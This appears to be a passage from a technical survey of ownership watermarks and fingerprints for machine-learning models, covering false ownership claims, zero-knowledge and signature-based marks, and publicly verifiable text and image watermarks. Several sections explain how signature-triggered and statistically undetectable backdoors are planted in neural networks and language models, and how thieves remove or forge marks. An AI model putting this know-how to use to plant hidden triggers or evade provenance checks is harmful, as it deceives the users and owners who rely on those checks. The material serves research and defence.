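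The main limitation is that the accuser needs data similar to the suspect's. Liu and colleagues accept that this requirement may protect valuable models trained on rare or private data, but they did not test this. They tested only image classifiers, and a classifier with ten labels or fewer can mislabel an image in only a few ways.

### Taking the choice of triggers away from the accuser

The attack works because the accuser chooses the triggers, so one remedy is to let the judge choose them. For a watermark like the one by Adi and colleagues, the judge would pick the pictures and labels and send them to the owner to embed. If the triggers depend on the model, the owner would have to submit the model first. In both cases, owners would have to involve the judge for every model they release, although few will be disputed.

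Fingerprints avoid most of this work because the owner registers only the model, and the judge makes the triggers if a dispute arises. The approach does not suit DAWN, whose triggers come from clients' queries, or dataset inference, where the accuser can manipulate the training data beforehand.

The iSeal scheme of Xiong and colleagues applies the idea to language models by having the judge draw test prompts from a registration authority's material. The authority uses a random key to set up an encoder that turns ordinary sentences into coded text, and the owner trains the model to recover the original sentences.

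Xiong and colleagues tried wrong keys, including one almost identical to the right key, on eleven marked models, and none triggered the mark. The training affected the models' other abilities. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, LLaMA2-13B's score fell from 60% to 59%, but Mistral-7B's fell from 64% to 55%.

### Checking triggers that the accuser has chosen

Liu and colleagues explain why, for watermarks, it is not enough for the accuser to prove that they made the triggers as the scheme prescribes. The scheme of Adi and colleagues lets the accuser start with any pictures, so they can choose adversarial ones and then prove that they carried out every later step correctly.

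For fingerprints, the owner calculates the triggers from the model, and a proof can cover that calculation. The proof must also cover the model's training, or the accuser could manipulate the model to get the desired triggers. Liu and colleagues describe the computation this requires as overwhelming. Proving that a large model was run correctly has since come to require much less computation, but training a model takes far more computation than generating a single answer.

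More practically, the judge can train several unrelated models, run the triggers on them, and reject the claim if these models would also count as copies. In the protocol of Adi and colleagues, the judge could do this with the opened half of the triggers, without seeing the rest. A persistent accuser might use repeated disputes to learn how the judge's models behave, then design triggers that produce the claimed outputs on the suspect's model but not on the judge's. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that judges limit the number of claims or charge for them.

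This check depends on timestamps. If the accuser can make its triggers after the suspect's model appears, it can tailor the triggers to that model, and the judge's models will not reveal this.

DAWN needs a different remedy because its hash, unlike the one in Chain & Hash, tolerates small changes to an input. Without this tolerance, a client could send two nearly identical pictures and notice that only one gets a wrong label. The tolerance also lets a false accuser alter a picture without changing the label that the hash assigns to it. In the experiments, more than 88% of the altered pictures kept their hash, and an accuser could discard the rest.

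Liu and colleagues suggest that DAWN's clients sign their queries so that the owner cannot alter them. An accuser could still collude with a client, so the judge might have to punish the client who signed the altered queries. Signing each query would add a lot of overhead, so clients might instead periodically sign a summary of many queries.

### Making innocent models harder to fool

Developers can protect themselves with *adversarial training*, which teaches a model to answer altered images correctly. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the score of a false claim from 94.3% to 32.5%. It also reduced the model's ordinary accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and it takes 3 to 30 times as long as standard training.

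Even the reduced score is above the 29.0% mixed threshold for Adi and colleagues' scheme. An accuser can also make larger alterations, although a judge may then notice them. Most of the burden falls on innocent developers, who would have to make every model more expensive and less accurate in case somebody accuses them.

### False claims about language models

Later work has found similar weaknesses in fingerprints for language models. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) examined HuRef, which compares two models by combining their weights with a chosen input. HuRef normally gave Llama2-7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B a similarity of 28%, but a specially chosen input raised it to 95%. Finding that input required both models, so requiring a commitment to the input before the second model existed would have prevented this attack.

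Zhang and colleagues also tested REEF, which compares two models' internal activations on a set of texts. Llama2-7B's similarity to seven unrelated models ranged from 0.19 to 0.25 on one dataset and from 0.59 to 0.68 on another. The second dataset raised the score for all seven, so an accuser could commit to it in advance. They consider this enough to support a false claim. But in the results they reproduce from earlier work, models derived from others scored above 0.92, so a high threshold might still separate derived models from unrelated ones.

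Their remedy is to calculate the fingerprint from the weights alone, so the accuser has no input to choose. The fingerprint uses quantities that stay the same if a thief reorders the weights without changing the model's behaviour. On a benchmark of 65 models, the method was 99.6% accurate, though they chose the threshold that worked best on that benchmark. The judge needs the weights of both models.

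Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, attacked three fingerprinting methods that compare image classifiers' responses for similarity without specifying what the responses should be. They used unusually easy images as triggers. Most models classify such images correctly and with great confidence, so independent models look alike. With one of the methods, ModelDiff, independent models looked more similar to the accuser's model than real copies did on average. With another, Zest, the difference shrank, but real copies still looked more similar.

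To prevent this, FIT-Print requires the responses to encode a target registered in advance, such as a 256-bit logo. Shao and colleagues set the threshold so that random triggers would pass with a probability of at most one in a billion. None of the 144 tests on independent models produced a false alarm. The bound does not cover false claims by a dishonest accuser, who would not choose triggers at random. Shao and colleagues tried and failed to make triggers that would work on independent models, but they have not proved that this is impossible. In a small trial, the method also recognised the language models GPT-2 and BERT. The method depends on a trusted registry, which does not yet exist.

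Other researchers would look for evidence outside the model. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) concedes that someone could use its method to claim another party's model, but argues that a court would normally also want records of training data, computing logs or electricity bills. Such records would help an innocent developer show how they trained a model, even if they had never registered it. *DistDNA* (2026) warns that similar responses are not enough to show that someone copied a model's weights, and recommends giving the accused a way to contest the result.

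### When the owner asks the questions

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) study the problem theoretically in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*. They reverse the usual roles, making the owner the verifier, who sends queries, and the suspect the prover, who answers them. The owner wants to find out whether the suspect trained a model independently or is using the owner's model, possibly altered.

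In this setting, a watermark is a way to produce an accurate model and a set of queries. A suspect who uses the model must make many mistakes on the queries, even after trying to remove the mark, and must be unable to distinguish them from ordinary queries. But someone with enough computing power to train their own model must be able to answer them well. Głuch and colleagues call this last condition *uniqueness*, and it prevents an honest owner from accusing an innocent developer.

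An *adversarial defence* is a way to train an accurate model that either answers difficult queries well or flags them as suspicious, without rejecting ordinary queries. A *transferable attack* is a way to produce queries that look ordinary but cause many mistakes in every model a party with similar resources could train.

Their main theorem is that every classification task a computer can learn has at least one of the three. The proof treats watermarking as a game between an owner who embeds marks and a suspect who tries to remove them. A good enough strategy for the suspect can be turned into a defence. If no such strategy exists, the owner has queries that users of the marked model cannot answer well. These queries give a watermark if an independent developer can answer them, and a transferable attack if nobody can.

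If learning the task takes a computation of size $S$, the theorem guarantees a watermark only against thieves whose computations are smaller than roughly $\sqrt{S}$. The same limit applies to attackers facing a defence. For a model that takes $10^{24}$ operations to train, $\sqrt{S}$ is $10^{12}$, which a modern graphics card can perform in less than a second. The formal result also holds only for some input sizes, which occur with a certain frequency.

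The triggers of Liu and colleagues fail the uniqueness condition because independent models misclassify them too. They also don't quite meet the theorem's definition of transferable attacks, because Liu and colleagues did not show that the altered images are indistinguishable from ordinary ones. The uniqueness condition covers only queries produced by the prescribed method, so it does not stop a dishonest owner from using different ones. A judge would still have to test the queries on independent models or control how the owner makes them.

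Because removing watermarks is linked to defending against attacks, a training method that protects innocent models from false claims might also help a thief remove the watermark from a stolen one. This conflict does not always arise. Głuch and colleagues construct tasks that have both a watermark and a defence, although the watermark is secure only against thieves with much less computing power than the owner.

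Głuch and colleagues also construct a task with a transferable attack, using encryption that allows calculations on data without decrypting it. Half of the inputs are encrypted, so the attacker can hide a difficult question among them without anyone seeing that it is unusual. The construction falls outside the theorem's setting because an encrypted question has many valid answers. They prove that any task with a transferable attack must be computationally complex, but whether ordinary image recognition is such a task remains open.

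## Models that carry a public puzzle or the owner's public key

A trigger set or a secret matrix is both the mark and the evidence for it, so an owner who shows the evidence reveals the mark. An owner can instead embed something that anyone may read, and base the claim on a separate secret that never enters the model. Craver's image watermark worked roughly this way, since the mark was a number and the owner proved knowledge of the exponent used to compute it. Later designs embed a hard mathematical puzzle or the owner's public signature key in a neural network.

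### One puzzle per member

*FedZKP* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) presents such a mark for *federated learning*, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. Each member trains a copy on its own data and sends the weights to a server, which averages them and returns the result. Every member should be able to prove ownership later, but the server should not, because it contributed no data.

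The puzzle is called *exact learning parity with noise*. A member draws a secret string of bits $s$, a random matrix of bits $A$, and an error string $e$ with a fixed number of ones, then publishes $A$ and

$$y = A s \oplus e,$$

where $\oplus$ means addition modulo 2. Each row of $A$ gives an equation about the secret bits, and each 1 in $e$ makes one published answer wrong. Suppose there are two secret bits and the published answers are $s_1 = 1$, $s_1 = 1$, $s_1 + s_2 = 0$, $s_2 = 0$ and $s_2 = 0$, exactly one of them wrong. The wrong one must be the sum, because the other four agree with each other. With hundreds of secret bits and a quarter of the answers wrong, nobody knows an efficient way to find the errors, provided there are enough equations.

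The server joins all the members' puzzles into one list and hashes it. Each member checks the hash, finds its own puzzle on the list, and counts the entries to make sure the server has not added one. The members then train the hash into the network's batch-normalisation weights, which scale the signals inside the network. A verifier reads a bit of the hash by multiplying these weights by one column of a public matrix and taking the sign of the result. The watermark reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

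This matrix has to be fixed before anyone trains the model. Otherwise, claimants could fit a matrix to somebody else's network, as they can with DeepSigns. In Yang and colleagues' scheme, a standards body can publish the matrix, or the members can agree on it among themselves.

### Proving knowledge of a solution

To claim a model, a member gives the verifier the list of puzzles. The verifier hashes it, reads the mark from the suspect's weights, and checks that the two strings differ in no more than a set number of bits. The member then proves in zero knowledge that they can solve one of the puzzles:

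1. The prover draws random strings $v$ and $f$ and a random shuffle $\pi$, and sends three commitments. $C_0$ contains $\pi$ and $t_0 = Av \oplus f$, $C_1$ contains $f$ in shuffled order, and $C_2$ contains $f \oplus e$ in the same shuffled order.
2. The verifier picks two of the commitments at random.
3. The prover opens them, and the verifier makes the matching check.

| Opened | What the verifier checks |
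|---|---|
| $C_0$ and $C_1$ | $t_0 \oplus f$ is $A$ times some string (it should be $Av$) |
| $C_0$ and $C_2$ | $t_0 \oplus (f \oplus e) \oplus y$ is $A$ times some string (it should be $A(v \oplus s)$) |
| $C_1$ and $C_2$ | The two strings differ in exactly as many places as $e$ has ones |

Opening all three would reveal $e$, and with it the secret. Any two show only random strings, or the errors in shuffled positions. Someone who cannot solve the puzzle can prepare for two of the three possible requests, so they pass a round with probability 2/3. It takes 219 rounds to reduce their chance of passing every round to $2^{-128}$. In the tests, 300 rounds took 2.2 seconds to generate and 17.9 seconds to check. Yang and colleagues prove the zero-knowledge property only for verifiers who follow the protocol.

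### The security claim and the size of the puzzle

A false claimant could also try to find a new puzzle whose hash is close to the mark already in the model. Yang and colleagues bound the probability that either method works by

$$\frac{kq}{2^n} \sum_{i=0}^{2t} \binom{n}{i} + q\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^d,$$

where $k$ is the number of hashes the attacker computes, $q$ the number of marks they have collected, $n$ the length of the mark, $t$ the number of wrong bits the verifier tolerates, and $d$ the number of rounds. The sum goes up to $2t$ because a thief can damage $t$ bits of the mark and the verifier then forgives another $t$. For a mark of 2,048 bits, a tolerance of about 365 keeps the chance of success per hash near $2^{-128}$.

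The bound does not cover an attacker who solves the puzzle, which would have been easy at the sizes used in the timing tests. The 300-round test used 600 equations with 500 unknown bits, and a quarter of the answers, 150, had to be wrong. An attacker can pick 500 independent equations, declare any 100 of them wrong, and solve for the unknowns with ordinary linear algebra. About half of the remaining 100 equations then come out wrong, which brings the total to about 150, and to exactly 150 in roughly one attempt in thirteen. This solution differs from the owner's secret, but it is valid and passes every check in the protocol.

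This shortcut stops working when the equations outnumber the unknowns by well over two to one. Yang and colleagues cite a recommendation of 512 unknowns for a fairly modest level of security, so a safe puzzle needs well over 1,024 equations. They report that checking time grows with the cube of that number, so their timings understate how long it would take to check a secure version.

### Removing or overwriting the hash

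The position of the mark, the matrix and the hash are all public, so a thief knows what to attack. The mark still survived 50 rounds of fine-tuning and the removal of redundant weights with no bit errors. Yang and colleagues also added random noise directly to the marked weights. To push a 2,048-bit mark in a ResNet-18 image classifier below the security limit, they had to add so much noise that accuracy fell from 94.1% to 78.6%.

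Random noise is a crude attack, and they did not test whether a thief could train a different hash into the same weights. Only one string can be read from those weights with the public matrix, so a new hash would replace the old one. About half of the bits would change, far more than the 365 that the security proof allows. When the members embedded the mark themselves, it took no more than five rounds of training and reduced accuracy only slightly. A thief with suitable training data might be able to do the same, so the results do not establish that the mark resists overwriting.

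A thief may not even need to retrain the model. *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* explains that the structural attack on DeepSigns works because most white-box verifiers read parameters in a fixed order. FedZKP also does this, so it probably has the same weakness. An owner who kept the original network could compare it with the stolen one and try to restore the order.

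### Signing a message instead

A companion design, *FedSOV*, by Yang, Gu and colleagues (2023), replaces the puzzles with public signature keys. The model carries a hash of all the members' public keys. After checking the hash, the verifier sends a member a random message. The member signs it with a secret key, and the verifier checks the signature with the member's public key. Signing takes about 11 milliseconds and checking about 40, compared with 18 seconds for checking FedZKP's proof.

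The random message stops an impostor from reusing a signature they saw in an earlier dispute. It should also name the parties and the case. Otherwise, a thief could forward the judge's message to the real owner under some pretext and pass on the owner's signature. Unlike the record of a live zero-knowledge proof, the signature can convince people who were not there.

Hashing the keys also lets FedSOV support more members. In an earlier scheme that gave each member a separate 100-bit mark, the share of bits read correctly fell towards 50%, the level expected by chance, as members joined. With FedSOV, that share stayed above 99%. However, the verifier still needs the suspect model's weights.

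### A classifier that checks signatures

A signature can work through an online service if the model itself checks it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes this as an attack. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves loans, and the company can then secretly get any application approved by changing a few digits in it.

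Their construction splits each input into a message $w$, a bit $y$ for the wanted answer, and a space $\sigma$ for a signature. A circuit beside the classifier $h$ holds the public key and checks the signature:

$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature on } (w, y), \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered model and the original differ, even if they can read the whole circuit. The public key is enough to recognise a signed input but not to make one.

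Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor *non-replicable* if seeing it work does not help anyone use it again. In the formal definition, the attacker has the model and may request signed versions of as many inputs as they like, choosing each after seeing the earlier results. They then try to produce a new input that changes the model's answer. The backdoor is non-replicable if they do practically no better than someone who had the model but saw no signed inputs. The definition makes this comparison because most classifiers have ordinary adversarial examples, which an attacker might find anyway.

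A judge who has seen a thousand signed inputs still cannot make a new one that triggers the circuit. It would have to contain a new valid signature, which is infeasible to produce without the secret key if the signature scheme is secure. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor that works by adding the same secret pattern to any input. One example is enough to learn that pattern, much as an ordinary trigger is good for only one test.

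### The watermark version and its results

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, turned this attack into a watermark. The owner gives an auditor a set of pictures, the wrong labels the model should give them, and a signature for each. Ngo and colleagues tested the watermark with a ResNet-18 classifier, 100 pictures of handwritten digits, and Dilithium2, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers.

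| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Triggers with valid signatures | Triggers without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | 100% | 14% |
| ImageNet | 80.11% | 100% | 0% |

The 14% is close to the 10% expected by chance with ten labels. The owner does not change the classifier's weights, so ordinary accuracy does not drop.

In the experiment, the owner signs only the picture and calculates its label with a keyed hash that uses the secret signing key. The circuit needs this label too, but if it contained the key in order to recalculate the label, a thief could read the key and sign anything. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by including the label in the signed message.

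Ngo and colleagues also gave 100 simulated customers copies with different keys and labels. Each copy scored 100% on its own labels and at most 23% on another customer's, so an owner could tell which customer had leaked a model.

They measured the running time only for the attack, which hides the message and signature in the lowest bits of a picture's pixels. With Dilithium2 and ResNet-18, extracting them took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying an ImageNet picture. The ratio was smaller for larger networks. A watermark that receives its signatures separately from the picture would avoid the extraction, but a thief's service may accept only pictures.

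Hiding the signature in the picture solves that problem, but the signature may not fit. A Dilithium2 signature has about 19,000 bits, too many to hide easily in the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 picture. Ed25519, an older scheme, needs only 512 bits. The backdoor also failed when the hidden data was even one pixel out of place, so a service that resizes or compresses its inputs would probably disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to inputs can neutralise such backdoors, and suggest error-correcting codes to make them more resistant.

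### Letting the judge choose the trigger

Ngo and colleagues have the owner prepare the triggers in advance. Non-replicability would also permit a live challenge like FedSOV's, but through the suspect's service. They do not propose this, so the following procedure is an inference from the design of Goldwasser and colleagues:

1. The judge chooses a picture and draws a label at random.
2. The owner signs the picture and label together and returns the signature.
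3. The judge checks it against the owner's registered public key, adds it to the picture, and submits the result to the suspect's service.
4. The judge checks whether the service returns the label.

An unrelated model with ten labels would give the right answer about one time in ten, so its chance of passing ten such challenges is about one in ten billion. The adversarial pictures of Liu and colleagues would not help a false claimant, because the judge chooses the picture and adds only the signature to it. The owner can repeat the test before any number of judges without using up triggers.

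### How a thief gets rid of the circuit

Fine-tuning does not weaken the mark, because the circuit is separate from the weights that change. Even if a thief trains the whole network, including the circuit, Goldwasser and colleagues expect most versions of the circuit to survive. The thief has no validly signed inputs, so the circuit always rejects the signature during training, and small changes to its weights do not affect the output. Gradient descent, the usual training method, would therefore leave those weights unchanged.

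A thief who has the full model can delete the circuit that checks the signature. In the version by Ngo and colleagues, this circuit is a separate block next to the classifier, so removing it doesn't change the classifier's accuracy. They prove that the mark survives any change to the classifier, assuming the thief leaves the block alone. The mark is therefore easily removable by the definition of Adi and colleagues. It is useful mainly against someone who runs a stolen model without inspecting it.

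The owner could try to hide the circuit inside the network. Goldwasser and colleagues build signature checks that look more like ordinary network layers, but cannot prove that nobody would notice them. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses obfuscation, which makes a program's inner workings hard to understand without changing what the program does, and proves that a signature-based backdoor can then be both undetectable and non-replicable. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa's *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows how to plant a different kind of backdoor in a large class of deep networks. A network that contains it is statistically almost indistinguishable from an honestly trained one, even to someone who has all the weights. Only the holder of the key can feasibly find very different inputs to which the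 network gives unusually similar outputs.

Hiding the circuit does not help against extraction, also called distillation. Ordinary queries contain no valid signatures, so the circuit does not affect the answers, and a model trained on them does not acquire it. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest limiting the number of queries or requiring users to authenticate. Neither would stop a paying customer who collects answers slowly, or a thief who already has the model and can query it without limit.

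### Who put the key there

A successful challenge shows that the claimant controls the key in the model, but anyone can add a key to a model they have obtained. A thief can delete the owner's circuit, attach their own, and pass every live challenge. The two claims would then look equally valid, because the thief's copy would carry only the thief's mark. With most trigger sets, it would carry the owner's mark as well.

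The owner needs a dated commitment to the complete marked model, because an early date for the key does not prove ownership. The thief may have registered a key years before stealing the model. With the commitment, a court could open it, compare the classifier inside with the thief's, and see which party had the classifier first.

Someone else can also put a public mark in a model that the mark's owner did not make. Once a member of a FedZKP group has proved ownership, the list of puzzles is public, so anybody can train the list's hash into a harmful model to make it look like the group's work. Nobody can force the members to prove ownership of that model, but they cannot prove that they did not make it.

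## Signatures embedded in outputs that anyone can check

A provider can also sign the text that its model writes. Any reader can then check the signature with the public key, without a secret detector or the provider's help. A signature in a file's metadata is lost when someone pastes the text into an email. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2023) therefore presents a scheme that hides the signature in the model's choice of words.

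### Spelling out a signature in hashes

The provider keeps a signing key and publishes the matching public key, together with a random string $r$ that goes into every hash. It then marks a text as follows:

1. The model writes a short opening block $t$ in the ordinary way.
2. The provider signs a hash of this block, $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(H_1(r \,\|\, t))$.
3. The provider adds error correction to the signature and masks the result with a second hash of the same block, $c = H_2(r \,\|\, t) \oplus \mathrm{Encode}(\sigma)$.
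4. The model writes a candidate for the next block, and the provider hashes it to a single bit. If this equals the first bit of $c$, the block stays. Otherwise the model writes another candidate.
5. The provider repeats step 4 for every remaining bit of $c$.

Suppose the text so far is "The match ended" and the next bit of $c$ is 1. The provider discards the candidate "in a draw after" because it hashes to 0, then keeps the next candidate, "with no winners", because it hashes to 1. Drawing candidates until one fits is called rejection sampling.

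A reader with the public key hashes the blocks after the opening to recover the bits of $c$. The reader then removes the mask, corrects any errors, and checks the signature against the hash of the opening block. A reader who does not know where the signature starts can try every position in the text.

### The length of a signed passage

The prototype uses BLS signatures, which are unusually short at 328 bits. Its blocks are 16 or 32 characters long. Fairoze and colleagues measure blocks in characters rather than tokens because software may split the same text differently when tokenizing it again.

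A candidate matches a given bit half the time, so the model needs two tries on average. If a block carries two bits, it needs four tries, which is still two per bit. In general, if each block has $\ell$ characters and carries $\beta$ of the $\lambda$ signature bits, the model has to write about

$$E = 2^\beta \cdot \frac{\lambda}{\beta} \cdot \ell$$

characters, including the ones the provider discards. The signed passage itself has $\ell + \ell\lambda/\beta$ characters. For the three settings in the experiments, without error correction, these formulas give:

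| Characters per block | Bits per block | Characters written | Length of the passage | Stretch that must survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 10,496 | 5,264 | 10,528 |
| 16 | 2 | 10,496 | 2,640 | 5,280 |
| 32 | 2 | 20,992 | 5,280 | 10,560 |

At six characters per word, the shortest passage is 440 words long and the other two are almost 900. Fairoze and colleagues report about 1,000 tokens for both settings with 16-character blocks and 2,000 for the third. These figures do not quite fit the formula, under which the second setting should need half as much text as the first.

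A provider could shorten the passage by putting more bits in each block. With eight bits per 16-character block, the passage would have 672 characters, but the model would have to generate about 168,000 characters to find it. Each block would also need hundreds of plausible versions, which 16 characters of English often do not allow.

Other signature schemes would make the passage longer. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* gives signature lengths of 512 bits for the common ECDSA scheme and at least 3,072 bits for the older RSA. With one bit per 16-character block, a 3,072-bit RSA signature would take about 8,000 words of text, and a Dilithium2 signature would take about 50,000.

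### How much has to survive

The last column of the table comes from the robustness theorem. The provider places signed passages end to end in a long text, so any stretch twice as long as one passage contains a complete one. The reader can find that passage however the rest of the text was changed.

The signature can be verified only if the passage carrying it is almost unchanged. If someone alters one character of the opening block, the block's hash no longer matches the signature. Each later block's hash also covers the blocks before it, so an altered word scrambles about half the bits that follow. If an editor changes one word in a hundred at random, a 440-word passage has about a 1.2% chance of surviving intact. A book would contain over a hundred such passages, so one might well survive, but ordinary copy-editing would probably remove the signature from a marked article.

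### Passages with little choice of words

Sometimes the model has practically no alternatives. After "The largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus", the next word is almost certainly "Rex". If "Rex" hashes to the wrong bit, the model could keep producing it indefinitely.

The provider therefore limits the number of tries. When the model reaches the limit, the provider accepts the closest candidate and leaves a wrong bit in the text, which the reader's error correction repairs. The prototype allows two such errors per signature, which increases the number of bits from 328 to 360 and makes the passage about 10% longer.

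Fairoze and colleagues tested this with ten prompts on OPT-2.7B, a small open model. Without error correction, some prompts took far longer than others because the generator got stuck. Allowing two errors removed most of these delays. But a text full of quotations or standard phrases could easily have more than two places where the generator gets stuck, and the algorithm then has to keep trying.

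The printed algorithms also contain a slip. The generator includes the intended bits in later hashes, while the detector includes the bits it reads. After a deliberate error, all their later hashes would differ, so both should use the bits actually in the text.

### What the signature protects

The proof of unforgeability assumes an attacker who has the public key and as many genuine marked texts as they like. If this attacker produces a new text that passes the check, the text must contain an opening block and a valid signature on that block's hash. If the block does not occur in any genuine text, the provider never signed it, so the attacker must have forged a signature, which cryptographers consider infeasible for BLS.

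This proof excludes texts that share a block with a genuine one, and a block may have only 16 characters. The signature covers only the opening block, not the thousands of characters that carry it. An attacker can copy a genuine opening, read the bits of $c$ from the text after it, and have another model write a different continuation that hashes to the same bits. This takes two tries per bit, as it does for the provider.

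Fairoze and colleagues discuss a version of this attack in which someone replaces blocks one at a time. They make it harder by having each hash depend on the earlier blocks, so an attacker can no longer replace one block without changing the later ones. But this does not seem to stop an attacker from rewriting all the blocks after the opening, one after another. A defamatory article could then begin with sixteen harmless characters from a real answer and pass as the provider's work. A longer opening block would force the attacker to copy more, but they could still write the rest of the article as they liked.

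### Who can tell that a text is marked

Fairoze and colleagues prove that nobody without the public key can feasibly distinguish marked text from the model's ordinary output. The mask makes each bit of $c$ look like a fair coin flip. Suppose the model has four equally likely ways to continue, two of which hash to 0 and two to 1. The bit selects one of these pairs, and the model picks a continuation from that pair at random, so each of the four still has a probability of one quarter.

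For this to work, the hash must split the model's options about evenly by probability. If a block has 20 bits of min-entropy, so no version of it has a probability above about one in a million, the split is almost always within a quarter of a percentage point of even. If one continuation has a probability of 90%, no even split exists, and forcing the bit would make the unlikely continuations appear about half the time. Error correction limits the number of such distortions.

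Anyone with the public key also has $r$ and can run the detector, so the result protects the text's quality more than the mark's secrecy. If no efficient test can find the mark without $r$, the mark cannot noticeably reduce the text's usefulness for any purpose that a computer could measure.

### Measured quality and running time

To check this in practice, Fairoze and colleagues had the model Mistral 7B write 250 continuations of news articles for each setting and asked GPT-4 Turbo to score them from 0 to 100. Every method, including ordinary generation, averaged between 27 and 40, and none was clearly better than the others. Scores varied so much within each method that the test could have missed a small loss of quality.

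The model was also prevented from ending its text before the signature was complete. A real service could not do this for a user who asks a short question, so most chat answers would carry no signature.

The detector took about 0.01 seconds when given the signature's starting position. A secret-key watermark by Christ and colleagues took 10 to 10,000 seconds to detect on the same texts. Generation was slower than without a watermark but about twice as fast as with that scheme. The provider could speed up generation further by testing many candidates at once.

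### Signatures that tolerate small changes

*Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) attributes the scheme's fragility to ordinary digital signatures, which fail if the signed text changes at all, and conjectures that cryptographers could build signatures that still verify after small changes. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) constructed such signatures in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*.

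The provider signs a *property-preserving hash*, a short summary that shows whether two texts differ in more than a set share of their bits. Each block of text is long enough to carry the summary and signature of the block before it. A reader extracts these, checks the signature, and compares the summary with the block it describes. The signatures form a chain that covers everything except the last block, so an attacker cannot keep a short opening and rewrite the rest.

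Like other marks that survive editing, this one can remain after a small change reverses the meaning, for example from "the drug is now safe" to "the drug is not safe". In one version of the scheme, the reader can calculate which bits changed and recover the original wording. A teacher could use this to see what a student copied from a model and judge whether the use was acceptable.

The scheme tolerates only replacements. If someone inserts a word, everything after it moves out of position and counts as changed. Lin and colleagues think signatures that also tolerate insertions are achievable. Their work is theoretical. The public version relies on the embedding method of Fairoze and colleagues, so the share of changes it can tolerate shrinks as the blocks get longer.

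### The same problem for images

A provider can hide a signature in the least visible details of an image. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* begins with a simple scheme in which the provider halves every colour value, rounds down, and signs the result. The provider then writes the signature into the lowest bit of each original value. A value of 137 becomes 136 or 137, and both give 68 when halved and rounded down, so adding the signature does not change what the provider signed. Nobody can see the difference, but saving the image in a compressed format destroys the mark.

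The robust version signs an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network calculates from an image and that should be similar for images that look alike. The provider calculates the embedding $e$, signs it, and hides both $e$ and the signature in the image with an ordinary robust watermark. A reader extracts the two and makes two checks:

1. The signature on $e$ is valid.
2. The embedding of the image in front of them is close to $e$.

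The image has to carry $e$ because the reader cannot recalculate it exactly. Adding the watermark and any later compression both change the image slightly, and a signature verifies only for the exact numbers that were signed.

The paper proves that the scheme works if its components do. The mark survives any change that both the hidden watermark and the embedding tolerate. To fake a mark, an attacker would have to either forge a signature or find a *collision*, which here means an image that looks different from the signed one but has nearly the same embedding. With a collision, the attacker could copy the hidden data from the signed image into the new one.

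### How easily embeddings collide

Since anyone must be able to run the check, the forger also has the embedding network and can use it to search for collisions. The paper tested how well existing networks resist this. It took photographs from the Copydays collection and paired each with a heavily altered copy and with an unrelated photograph.

Without an attacker, the best networks almost always rated the copy as more similar. DINOv2 reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.990, and SSCD reached 0.986. This area is the chance that a random matching pair scores higher than a random unrelated pair, so guessing would give 0.5.

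A standard 20-step attack then adjusted the pixels so that the network would rate copies as dissimilar and unrelated photographs as similar. Changing each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 255 reduced SSCD's result to 0.057, meaning it rated the unrelated pair as more similar almost every time. DINOv2 was more resistant, but the paper concludes that an attacker could efficiently break every network it tested. A stronger attack would probably reduce the results further.

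Apple introduced NeuralHash in 2021 to recognise known images of child sexual abuse. It ran on users' own devices, and researchers soon found ways to produce collisions.

Storage is a smaller obstacle. The paper puts the limit for TrustMark, a public image watermark, at about 200 bits, while a BLS signature on the most widely used curve needs 384. An embedding of 500 numbers with 8 bits each would add 4,000. The image could instead carry a reference to a database, but then nobody could check the signature while the database was offline. According to the paper, watermark capacity will probably improve, and the embedding is the main barrier. More accurate networks were somewhat more resistant, which gives some hope, but the correlation was weak.

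Lin and colleagues are more optimistic. They suggest replacing the neural embedding with a property-preserving hash, for which nobody can feasibly find collisions. Similarity is then hard to define. Their hash compares images by counting differing bits, and an unnoticeable change in a colour value from 127 to 128 flips all eight of its bits. A hash based on numerical distance exists under a recent cryptographic assumption, but they warn that it may be impractical for ordinary images. Cropping or resizing would also move the pixels, which could make two similar pictures count as different.

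### Separate networks for marking and detecting

Other designs avoid embedding a full signature. Some keep the detector secret and prove its result, and others publish only half of a statistical key. *An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) presents UPV, which uses one neural network for marking and another for detecting.

The marking network uses a few recent tokens to determine which candidates for the next token are "green". The model is then more likely to choose a green token, as in the scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. The public detection network takes a whole text as input and outputs only whether it is watermarked, so it does not directly reveal which tokens are green. The provider trains it on random token sequences labelled by the marking network. The two networks share the part that turns tokens into numbers,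 which makes the detector easier to train.

UPV needs much less text than a signature does. On texts of about 200 tokens from LLaMA 7B, the public detector missed 3.2% of the marked texts and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the unmarked ones. A detector with the secret key missed 1.0% and wrongly flagged none.

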